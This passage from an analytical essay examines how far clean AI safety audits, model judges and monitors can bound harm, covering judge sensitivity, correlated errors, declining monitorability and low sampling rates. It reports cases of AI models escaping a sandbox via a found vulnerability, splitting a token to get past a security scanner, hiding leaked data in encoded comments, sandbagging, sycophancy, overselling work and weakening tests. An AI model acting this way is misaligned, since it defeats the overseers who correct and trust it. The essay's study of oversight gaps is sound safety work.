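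The estimator also becomes unstable when s is close to a, because it divides by the difference between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured that difference for judges that graded answers to exam questions. For one judge on biology questions, the difference was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, with an interval that included zero. Using the same error rates for two models can therefore mislead. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence. A developer that measured its judge's error rates on last year's model therefore has reason to measure them again on this year's.

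The hardest case is an audit with no flags, where the numerator becomes −a and the estimate is zero or below. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to count similar pairs across reviews of scientific papers, and sets the result to zero whenever the flag rate is below the false alarm rate, which was 3.2% in that study. Under the same rule and false alarm rate, an audit of 10,000 transcripts with fewer than about 320 flags would produce an estimate of no harm.

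Zhang and colleagues encountered this case in a batch of 100 conversations, where the gate passed every conversation but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a gate passes everything, nobody can bound the true rate without independent human data. If the gate's sensitivity s were known and above zero, the upper limit would still be 3/(n × s), but an estimate of s taken from other data can be badly wrong. In another count, of recurring patterns of failure, the gate had caught two of nine. Using that 22% as its sensitivity would have given an upper limit of 13.5% defective conversations. The gate's sensitivity to the 23 confirmed defects was apparently zero, so there was no valid limit.

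These corrections also assume that human judgment is correct, as Lee and colleagues say explicitly, and better statistics cannot remove that assumption. If the people who label the comparison set do not recognize a harm, they label the transcript harmless. A model judge that misses the same harm is then scored as correct, and its measured sensitivity goes up.

### When sensitivity is itself an estimate

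Suppose the developer mixes 60 planted transcripts, each with a known problem, into the sample, and reviewers flag 48 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but with only 60 planted transcripts, the true sensitivity may be lower. A cautious developer combines two limits, each with 97.5% confidence. The lower limit on sensitivity is 67.7%. The upper limit on the rate of confirmed flags, after 10,000 clean transcripts, is 0.0369%, compared with about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Each limit fails at most 2.5% of the time, so both hold at least 95% of the time. Dividing the upper limit on flags by the lower limit on sensitivity gives an upper bound on the rate of harm of about 0.055%, compared with 0.0375% if the sensitivity were exactly 80%.

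Uncertainty about sensitivity weakens the bound much more when sensitivity is low. If reviewers flag only 6 of the 60, the lower limit on sensitivity is 3.8% and the bound on harm is about 1%, more than three times the bound that the 10% estimate would give. If they flag none, the lower limit is zero and there is no bound.

These figures apply only to the kinds of harm that the developer planted. The 60 transcripts might contain five kinds, with twelve examples of each. Reviewers could score 48 by catching about four in five of every kind, or by catching every example of four kinds and none of the fifth. In the second case, the bound of 0.055% is wrong for the fifth kind. The developer can detect this by scoring each kind separately, but only for the kinds it planted. It cannot plant a kind of harm that nobody has described. A later section considers whether some other test can substitute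 for doing so.

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the true rate in the labeled set differs from the rate in real use, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. A developer preparing an audit can therefore plant harms far more densely than they occur in traffic. But if the traffic contains kinds of harm that the planted set lacks, the judge's sensitivity will probably differ too, which would violate that condition. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* lists its assumption of constant sensitivity across all 65,704 pairs as a limitation, even though its judge had a single, well-defined task.

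### More transcripts or slower reading

Since the bound depends on n × s, a developer with a fixed budget can tighten it by having reviewers read more transcripts or read each one more carefully. Suppose the developer has 100 hours of human review. If reviewers spend two minutes on each transcript, they read 3,000 and catch 20% of the harms in them. A clean result then bounds the harm rate at 3/(3,000 × 0.2), or 0.5%. If they spend twenty minutes on each, they read 300 and catch 90%, and the bound is 3/(300 × 0.9), or 1.1%. Faster reading gives the tighter bound because it covers ten times as many transcripts, while sensitivity is only 4.5 times lower.

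The result reverses for a harm that a quick read never reveals. To find one, a reviewer might have to check a citation, run some code or compare an early message with a much later one, and two minutes is not enough for that. In the ordering agent's conversations, a customer who said "just confirm my order" could be referring to a proposal several messages back, and only a reviewer who went back to that proposal would notice that the agent had lost track of it or changed the price.

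| Use of 100 hours | Bound on harms that a quick read catches 20% of the time | Bound on harms that a quick read never reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 quick reads | 0.5% | none |
| 300 slow reads | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1,500 quick and 150 slow | 0.7% | 2.2% |

The table assumes that a slow read catches 90% of both named and unnamed harms. Quick reading stops being the better choice once its sensitivity falls below 9%, since 3,000 transcripts at 9% provide the same information as 300 at 90%. The developer can measure whether quick reading exceeds 9% for named harms but has to guess for unnamed ones, which is an argument for dividing the hours between quick and slow reading. Dividing them is never the best choice for a particular harm, but it provides some information about both kinds.

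Lee and colleagues study a version of this choice in which a model judge marks unlimited answers and people label a few. The developer can use the human labels to correct for the judge's errors, or ignore the judge and estimate the rate from the labels alone. On a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, all seven judges they tested were too inaccurate for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone. Under their formula, a judge must be much more accurate to help when the rate is low. If 5 in 10,000 transcripts are harmful and the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones, it has to be right about 99.95% of the time before it improves on the human labels. Even where the human labels alone give the more precise estimate, a few hundred are not enough for rare harms, because a random sample of that size would usually contain no harmful transcripts.

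### Clean assessments of a whole model

The argument about sensitivity applies to any inspection that finds nothing, including the alignment assessments that developers run before releasing a model. In July 2026, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, argued that a clean assessment is worth only as much as its true-positive rate (its sensitivity). Here, that is the chance that the assessment would have raised a concern if the model had been dangerously misaligned.

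An assessment of one model gives a verdict on that model, whereas a transcript audit gives a rate. We can therefore calculate how much a pass should lower the developer's suspicion that the model is dangerously misaligned. Suppose that suspicion starts at 10% and a sound model always passes. A pass lowers it to 1.1% if the assessment would catch 90% of misaligned models, to 5.3% if it would catch half, and to 9.1% if it would catch one in ten. If the assessment never catches a misaligned model, the suspicion stays at 10%, however many tests it includes. The false alarm rate matters as well. A pass also leaves the suspicion at 10% if the assessment fails half of misaligned models and half of sound ones, which is why Feng and colleagues exclude judges whose detection and false alarm rates are equal.

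Pan's example is the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic used heavily inside the company and released to a limited group of customers. Anthropic stated that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals. It also stated that it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. The conclusion about goals depends on this second claim, which concerns the assessment's sensitivity. If the model could hide its aims from the evaluators, the test results would have been much the same whether or not it had dangerous goals.

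Before using the model more widely for internal agentic work, Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the company acknowledged that the most concerning behaviors emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The company had worried most about long-running tasks with network access, which were hard to test thoroughly in a short time. This single case gives no figure for the review's true-positive rate, but it suggests that the rate was low for the behaviors that later caused most concern. It also suggests that a longer review might have raised the rate, as slower reading does for a transcript.

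Pan's point is harder to answer when testing a whole model than when auditing transcripts. A developer can plant 60 harmful transcripts in an afternoon, but it cannot easily obtain 60 dangerously misaligned models. If it trains models to be misaligned for the test, they may be easier to detect than a model that became misaligned by accident.

### What a bound on recognizable harm is still worth

Whatever the review's sensitivity, after 10,000 clean transcripts the developer can still be 95% confident that at most 3 in 10,000 transcripts in the frame contain a harm that this review would have flagged and confirmed. This holds because the bound applies to s × p, not p alone. It also offers more than a checklist, whose sensitivity to an unlisted harm is zero by design.

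Suppose that a checklist raises sensitivity to named harms from 80% to 95% but reduces sensitivity to unnamed ones from 10% to zero. With 10,000 clean transcripts, the checklist lowers the limit on named harms from 0.0375% to 0.032%, but the developer loses its 0.3% limit on unnamed harms. Most developers should prefer the open question, or ask it in addition to the checklist. For example, the ordering agent's judge had three fixed scores with no place for a lost order or a wrong cart, but its open text field contained 114 notes about such problems.

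The sample can also still be useful after reviewers miss a harm, because it can be reread. If researchers describe a harm in September that reviewers would not have recognized in March, the developer can have the March transcripts read again with that harm in mind. The second reading may be far more sensitive, and the developer can now measure its sensitivity by planting examples. This gives the developer a limit on the rate of that harm in March, but six months late.

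The reply is a good argument for open-ended review over a checklist, but it does not support the claim that made the audit attractive, that harm of any kind is limited to 3 in 10,000. That limit covers only harm that reviewers recognize. To get a limit on all harm, the developer has to divide it by the reviewers' sensitivity, and for unnamed harms the developer may not know that number even roughly. The limit is 0.3% if the sensitivity is 0.1 and 30% if it is 0.001, and the 10,000 transcripts would look equally clean in both cases.

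## Whether better AI reviewers will close the gap

On the third view, low sensitivity is a temporary problem. Recognizing a harm takes knowledge and reasoning, so reviewers should miss fewer harms as models become more capable, which would raise s in the formula p ≤ 3/(n × s). Models can also read far more transcripts than people can, which raises n. If sensitivity to unnamed harms rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and the sample grew from 10,000 clean transcripts to a million, the limit on those harms would fall from 0.3% to 0.0006%. Old samples would become more informative too, because the developer could have a new model reread the March transcripts before anyone had named the harm in them.

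The main evidence that better AI reviewers will close the gap is Sheahan's study of ChatGPT conversations, published at OpenAI in early 2026. She found that more capable models were better at detecting misaligned behavior, and inferred that detection in real use will keep improving as models do.

### A search that starts from the user's mood

Sheahan starts from the idea that users react when an assistant fails them, sometimes without realizing anything is wrong. She used OpenAI's internal reasoning models as judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then consider whether misaligned behavior by the assistant might explain the change. For each problem, the judges quoted evidence and described the apparent effect on the user. Models then clustered the diagnoses to find common themes. The search covered millions of conversations in several languages, and nobody told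 the judges which failures to expect. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to violate OpenAI's Model Spec.

In one conversation, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, which could have meant certain cells or whole rows. The assistant assumed whole rows and supplied the code without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and lost all their data. In another, the assistant repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before it admitted this. The eight replies that ended with the same offer also came from this search. The user eventually asked the assistant to stop, and the judge identified the repetition as the problem.

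As a check, Sheahan compared the clusters for different models. The judges found GPT-5 less warm than GPT-4o but less prone to untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions. These findings matched public feedback and OpenAI's own tests, which suggests that the judges respond to real differences in behavior. However, people had already noticed all of these differences.

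### What the ranking of judges measures

To compare judges, Sheahan built a test set of harmless and problematic conversations from ChatGPT traffic and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behavior. Problems were more common in the set than in real use. GPT-5 did best, followed by o3 and then o1, both in agreement with human experts' severity scores and in F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of problems found. Giving a judge more time to think also helped, but less than using a more capable model.

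The higher F1 scores came from finding more of the problems, so sensitivity improved on this test. Sheahan concludes that o1, which was only about a year old, had not been capable enough for this kind of auditing. The improvement is encouraging for harms that experts can label, but the test doesn't measure whether models are getting better at finding harms that experts overlook. If a judge noticed such a harm, the test would count it as a false alarm, so a model that had become better than the experts could score lower than one that only agreed with them.

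Sheahan attributes the better judges' gains to picking up more of what users express, both openly and subtly. A judge can depend heavily on what users express. She notes that the problem with the Excel macro would have been difficult to detect if the user had not reported the lost data. The gift-card request described earlier entered the search only because the user's draft message mentioned their own distress, and she calls this a fortunate catch.

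The judges found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, so they don't rely on complaints alone. But the search doesn't give a rate for all traffic. Estimating that rate requires a random sample, in which many harmful transcripts would lack the change in mood that helped the judges in Sheahan's study.

Other evidence suggests that skill at spotting familiar misbehavior does not carry over easily to unfamiliar kinds. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 3,010 examples, half of which contained misbehavior. Open-weight models missed more of it than proprietary ones, as expected under the third view. The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 154,000 examples of known, easily constructed misbehavior. It improved mainly on similar misbehavior and did not reliably improve on strategies it had not seen. Because the model was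 so small, this is only weak evidence about the effect of greater general capability. But it is a reason to doubt that developers could prepare reviewers for unnamed harms by training them on named ones.

### Blind spots that models share

A model reviewer may also miss a harm because it would have made the same mistake itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) showed this effect on multiple-choice questions by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Judges marked wrong answers correct when they had chosen the same ones, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

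On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure of similarity. They also had nine models judge free-text answers as right or wrong. All nine favored models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. The researchers warn that AI systems overseeing one another may share blind spots.

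More recent models share many errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The table gives results for 400 pairs of responses. Its fourth column shows how many independent judges each group is equivalent to, calculated as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

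| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models still make far fewer errors than the small ones, so these results are compatible with the claim that better models make better reviewers. What they weaken is the case for adding a second or third reviewer to catch what the first one missed. If two reviewers each miss a share m of harmful transcripts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

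m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If one reviewer catches 10% of unnamed harms, 10,000 clean transcripts would put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of those harms. Adding a second reviewer who also catches 10% would lower the limit to 0.16% if the two reviewers' misses were independent, because together they would catch 19%. If their misses had a correlation of 0.56, they would catch 14% together, and the limit would be 0.21%.

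That correlation was measured on choices between pairs of responses, and it could be higher or lower for unnamed harms. Some of it may also come from mistakes in the reference answers, since good judges will all appear to err wherever the reference is wrong. But stronger judges don't seem to remove the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that their errors were correlated, and this remained true with each vendor's higher-tier model.

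Using a reviewer from another company may still help. In *When Does a Second Model Help*, Song (2026) had models look for planted errors in code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by a different model together found 56.7%. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment's records also had problems, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

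Some blind spots affect nearly all model reviewers. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave eight designs of model judge the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note with a single known error. The judges scored the note below a correct version 79–94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question and having several judges vote did not raise detection to a usable level. Listing the facts in the consultation and checking each one against the note helped, but the better of two methods that did this still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

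Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. An open-ended audit could have trouble catching an assistant's failure to pass on a warning for the same reason. In an earlier study they cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, so people and models may have different weaknesses.

### When transcripts contain less evidence

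Even a perfect reviewer can flag only what a transcript reveals. Let e be the share of harmful transcripts that contain enough evidence to recognize the harm, and r the chance that a reviewer flags one of those. Sensitivity is then

s = e × r

Better reviewers raise r, but e depends on the model under review and on what the developer stores. If r rises from 60% to 80% while e falls from 90% to 60%, sensitivity (r × e) falls from 54% to 48%.

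For some harms, the model's written reasoning is the main evidence. If a model does poor work on a safety research task, its reasoning may show whether it failed on purpose or could not do better, even when its actions do not. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, states that this evidence has become less dependable. Astra's monitorability (how well a monitoring system can detect misbehavior from its records) was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information.

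OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests, in which each model carried out tasks under ordinary conditions and a monitor then answered a question about what the model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced the model's answer. The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the written reasoning. It also did worse when it saw the reasoning together with the actions and outputs, which is close to what a reviewer would see in an audit. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol for both models, so a change in reviewers cannot explain the difference. When it saw only actions and outputs, it did better on Astra, sometimes because Astra was clumsier. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments while Sol used subtler methods, such as acrostics.

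Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none, and no reviewer can recover reasoning that the model did not write down. A better reviewer could still recover part of the loss. In some coding tasks, Astra described a workaround for a constraint as ordinary restructuring of the code, and a more skeptical monitor might not have accepted that description.

A transcript can lack evidence of an influence even when nobody intended to hide it. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added irrelevant details to requests, such as a passing remark that an airline had been criticized for its labor practices. The remark could change which flight a model recommended, while the model's reasoning discussed only factors like price and timing. The monitor was told exactly which detail to look for.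 In two of four kinds of task, it still detected the influence 41 to 46 percentage points less often than when the researchers had told the model to act on the detail and conceal it. Using other judge models or prompts did not recover the missed cases. In one setting, a well-meant instruction to focus on practical factors left the influence in place but cut detection from 16% to 5%.

Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating between upper and lower case. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (chunks of text), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When instructed to, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes evade monitors during sabotage. OpenAI emphasizes that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade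 monitoring. The decline under ordinary conditions is more worrying for an audit of ordinary traffic, because it occurred without such instructions.

It is unclear whether the decline will continue. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that can reuse the same layers to do more computation before writing anything, alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and is investigating ways to reverse that change and to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

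Reviewers with less evidence would catch less misbehavior, and the drop would be easy to mistake for better behavior. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehavior by Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI based these judgments on the models' written reasoning. If the monitor caught 60% of Sol's serious misbehavior but only 28% of Astra's, it would have produced the same drop in flags even if both models behaved equally badly. At least some of the improvement is probably real, because in separate tests of outcomes in simulated workplaces, Astra caused unintended harm in 3.4% of cases and Sol in 18.8%. But to turn the flag counts into limits on harm, OpenAI would need to know the monitor's sensitivity for each model.

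## What open-ended audits of AI systems have found and missed

Williams and colleagues have come closest to publishing the kind of limit the developer wants. In a study OpenAI released in June 2026, they predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They then audited GPT-5.4's conversations and found no new kind of misbehavior.

### Testing a model on conversations it never had

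An unreleased model has no traffic to sample, so Williams and colleagues use a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. They first run an automated open-ended audit of these replies, then use model graders to estimate how often each listed kind of misbehavior occurs. After the release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check the estimates.

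Real conversations help because models usually recognize a test and may behave differently in one. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it answered yes for about 99% or more of those from traditional test sets, but for only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

For known kinds of misbehavior, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases in which the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts from OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were right in seven. But for GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

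### Where the 0.003% comes from

The sample contained about 700,000 conversations from two weeks in March 2026, and the exact threshold was 0.00286%. The rule of three gives a similar figure for 100,000 conversations (3/100,000, or 0.003%), but the similarity is a coincidence because the threshold was calculated differently.

Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect a new kind of misbehavior by its tenth occurrence, so they looked for the lowest rate at which a kind would almost certainly occur at least ten times in the sample. At a rate of 0.00286%, the sample would contain 20 cases on average and fewer than ten only 0.5% of the time. If there are at most ten new kinds, the chance that any kind above that rate occurred fewer than ten times is at most 5% (10 × 0.5%). If there were twenty, the confidence level would drop from 95% to 90%.

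The limit applies to each kind of behavior separately, so ten new kinds just below the threshold could together affect 0.0286% of conversations. That is close to the 3 in 10,000 that the developer in our example gets from 10,000 clean transcripts. Williams and colleagues needed seventy times as many conversations to reach this total, but they require less of their reviewers, who can miss a kind entirely as long as it occurs fewer than ten times.

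The team registered the hypothesis publicly on March 6, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until April 21. The developer can therefore be fairly sure that the team did not choose the rule to suit the result. But the team says little about how the automated audit searches conversations, so an outsider has no good way to judge whether it would find everything that occurs ten times.

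The result also depends on what counts as new. Under the registered rule, a behavior is new only if it fits none of the 20 categories that OpenAI already tracked. Some of these are broad, such as concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work, and misstating the output of tools. An unfamiliar way of misleading users could easily fit one of them, and the audit would then count it as an old kind of misbehavior. This rule is reasonable if the aim is to keep the list complete, but it means that an audit could find surprising behavior and still report no new kind.

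### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do arithmetic, is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. It is therefore their only test of the audit's sensitivity, and the test was fairly easy because the behavior was relatively common.

A sample of 700,000 turns would contain about 246 cases at the rate later measured for GPT-5.4, 35.2 per 100,000 turns. A behavior at the 0.00286% threshold would produce only 20. The test was also retrospective, so it required a behavior that someone had already noticed, and such behaviors will tend to be the easier ones to notice.

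For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, about a twentieth of the actual rate. The simulated replies contained far fewer cases. The gap did not come from a failure to recognize the behavior, because OpenAI knew about it by then and the same grader measured both rates. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the environment in which they generated the replies and the one ChatGPT runs in. They estimate that without such differences, their largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

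The error still matters for audits done before a model's release. At the forecast rate, 700,000 simulated replies would contain about 12 cases of calculator hacking, barely more than the ten that the audit is assumed to need. A somewhat rarer behavior could fall below ten in the simulation and still be common in real use. This error doesn't affect the 0.003% limit, because Williams and colleagues tested it on production traffic after the release.

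The problem is likely to be greater for agents, whose behavior depends on what their tools return. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tool output, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a GPT-5.4 judge shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the session's date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. It therefore seems possible to simulate agents realistically, at least where the developer has kept this much of the original setting.

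### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released and soon withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them excessively. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a critical essay, traces the behavior to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, some testers had sensed before the release that something was off, although the metrics did not show it.

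A random audit would almost certainly have included examples of this flattery, since it was widespread, but it is much less clear whether reviewers would have flagged them. A reply that calls a mediocre business plan brilliant may look merely friendly when a reviewer reads it in isolation. Suppose 5% of replies were excessively flattering and reviewers flagged one in fifty of those. A sample of 10,000 replies would contain about 500 flattering ones and produce about ten flags. A second reader might well dismiss all ten as a matter of tone, which would leave a final count of zero.

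Unlike these reviewers, the testers could use the model for a while and compare it with the version they were used to, which makes a general shift in manner easier to notice. An audit could imitate this by showing reviewers the old and new versions' replies to the same messages and asking what had changed. But even if reviewers found a change, the developer would still have to decide how many individual transcripts were harmful before it could state a rate.

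OpenAI's list now includes two related categories, encouraging harmful emotional dependence and reinforcing delusional beliefs. Simulation predicted the first poorly. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, slightly fewer than under GPT-5.2, but then measured 32.1. This may be because the method regenerates only a single reply, while dependence develops over many. But they found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, so this explanation is far from certain.

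### A model that kept trying

Developers find some failures only because they give a new model to their own staff first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered, and the company paused access.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked participants to submit results to a public GitHub repository. Its sandbox was designed to block this, so it spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one, and published the submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

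In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner stopped it because its code contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It said in its comments to the user, and in its reasoning, that this was to get around the scanner.

Whether a random audit would have found these cases depends first on its sampling frame. The main study by Williams and colleagues covered ChatGPT users, so no sample from it, however large, could have included them. An audit of the internal runs might have found them. OpenAI does not report how many runs or failures there were, so we cannot calculate how large a sample would have been needed. Because only some employees had access, reviewing every run may have been feasible anyway.

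A reviewer who read the whole run would probably have flagged the token case, since the model said what it was doing. Joining two pieces of text is ordinary programming, so someone who saw only one action at a time could easily have missed the problem. OpenAI also concluded that actions need to be reviewed in context, and built a monitor that follows the entire run and can pause it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Some reviewers would give a higher rating to one miss, a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if the command had not timed out. The replay is also weak evidence about unfamiliar failures, since OpenAI had designed the safeguards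 in response to incidents like these.

### How much a small sampling rate can miss

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document on rud.is, the share of traffic that automated monitors review varies by type, from 100% for some output from common agent tools down to 0.02%.

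If a monitor reviews a random share f of all runs, and k runs contain a harm, the chance that it reviews at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^k. At 0.2%, the chance of sampling at least one of 100 affected runs is

1 − 0.998^100 = 18%

The table applies this formula to four of the sampling rates. The last column gives the largest number of affected runs that is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a perfect reviewer finding nothing in the sample.

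| Type of traffic | Share reviewed | Chance of sampling any of 10 affected runs | Chance of sampling any of 100 | Affected runs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | 10 |
| Output with extended reasoning and tool use | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | 58 |
| Other internal API traffic with tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
| All other traffic | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | about 15,000 |

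The last column is roughly 3/f, whatever the amount of traffic. A company that reviews 0.2% of a hundred million runs reads 200,000 of them, which gives a tight limit on the rate. But the limit on the number of affected runs is 1,500, the same as if it had reviewed 0.2% of one million. When a single case of a harm is serious, the number of cases matters more than the rate.

These figures are for a monitor that samples whole runs. If it samples single requests instead, a run with 200 requests has a 33% chance that at least one is reviewed, so the monitor would almost certainly review at least one request from 100 such runs. The reviewed requests might show only harmless steps, although a request late in a run often includes much of the earlier history.

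According to rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. It is unclear which incidents these were. The same post attributes the higher estimate mainly to tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose transcripts Anthropic had not yet reviewed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats the AISI case as separate from three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during misconfigured evaluations. The 18% is therefore best read as an illustration of what a 0.2% sampling rate can miss, not as an explanation of why Anthropic missed anything.

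More is documented about how Anthropic found its own incidents. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and reported three incidents on July 30. The Office of US Rep. Casar asked what those runs covered and whether there had been any other incidents. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed outside systems in January, and says that Anthropic discovered it only in August.

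If each of these four incidents occupied one transcript, a random 0.2% sample of the 481 million transcripts, or 962,000, would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Reviewers might also have missed an incident in a transcript they read, because they would have had to realize that the targets were real. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, and attacking is the assigned task in a hacking exercise.

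The AISI tests show how much the choice of which transcripts to sample from can change the odds of finding harmful behavior. rud.is reports that AISI ran one challenge 122 times and that in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet. A reviewer who read a random 30 of the 122 transcripts would have had about a 95% chance of reading at least one of those ten. A developer who suspects that certain evaluations are riskier than ordinary traffic can therefore gain a lot by sampling them separately, at a much higher rate.

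### Measured rates for named misbehavior

Researchers can produce much more informative numbers when they know what they are looking for. In August 2026, one group examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from its own traffic. After reading individual sessions, the researchers chose two patterns to measure: overselling, in which an agent gives the user a better picture of its work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens testing or review without permission.

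Claude Opus 5 judged each pattern using detailed written instructions with worked examples. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe finding before deciding whether to uphold it. Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Across all 8,600 sessions, each appeared in around 2%, or roughly 170 sessions.

In one of the worked examples, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a specific choice for each one and saved these choices as the user's decisions, in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user found out only by asking where the answers had come from.

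When a pattern occurs in 2% of sessions, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one case, so reviewers in an open-ended audit would soon encounter both patterns. The written instructions give reviewers a consistent way to separate severe cases from minor ones. Without them, two reviewers could read the same sessions and report quite different rates.

Where the line is drawn also affects comparisons with other studies. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 misrepresented completed work in 259 of every 100,000 ChatGPT turns (about 0.26%). This is a seventh of the severe overselling rate in SWE-chat, but that rate is per coding session, which can contain many turns, and the two studies defined the behavior differently. The coding figures may also be too low, because the researchers concentrated on removing false alarms from the severe cases, and the second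 model checked only findings the first had made.

### What OpenAI does now

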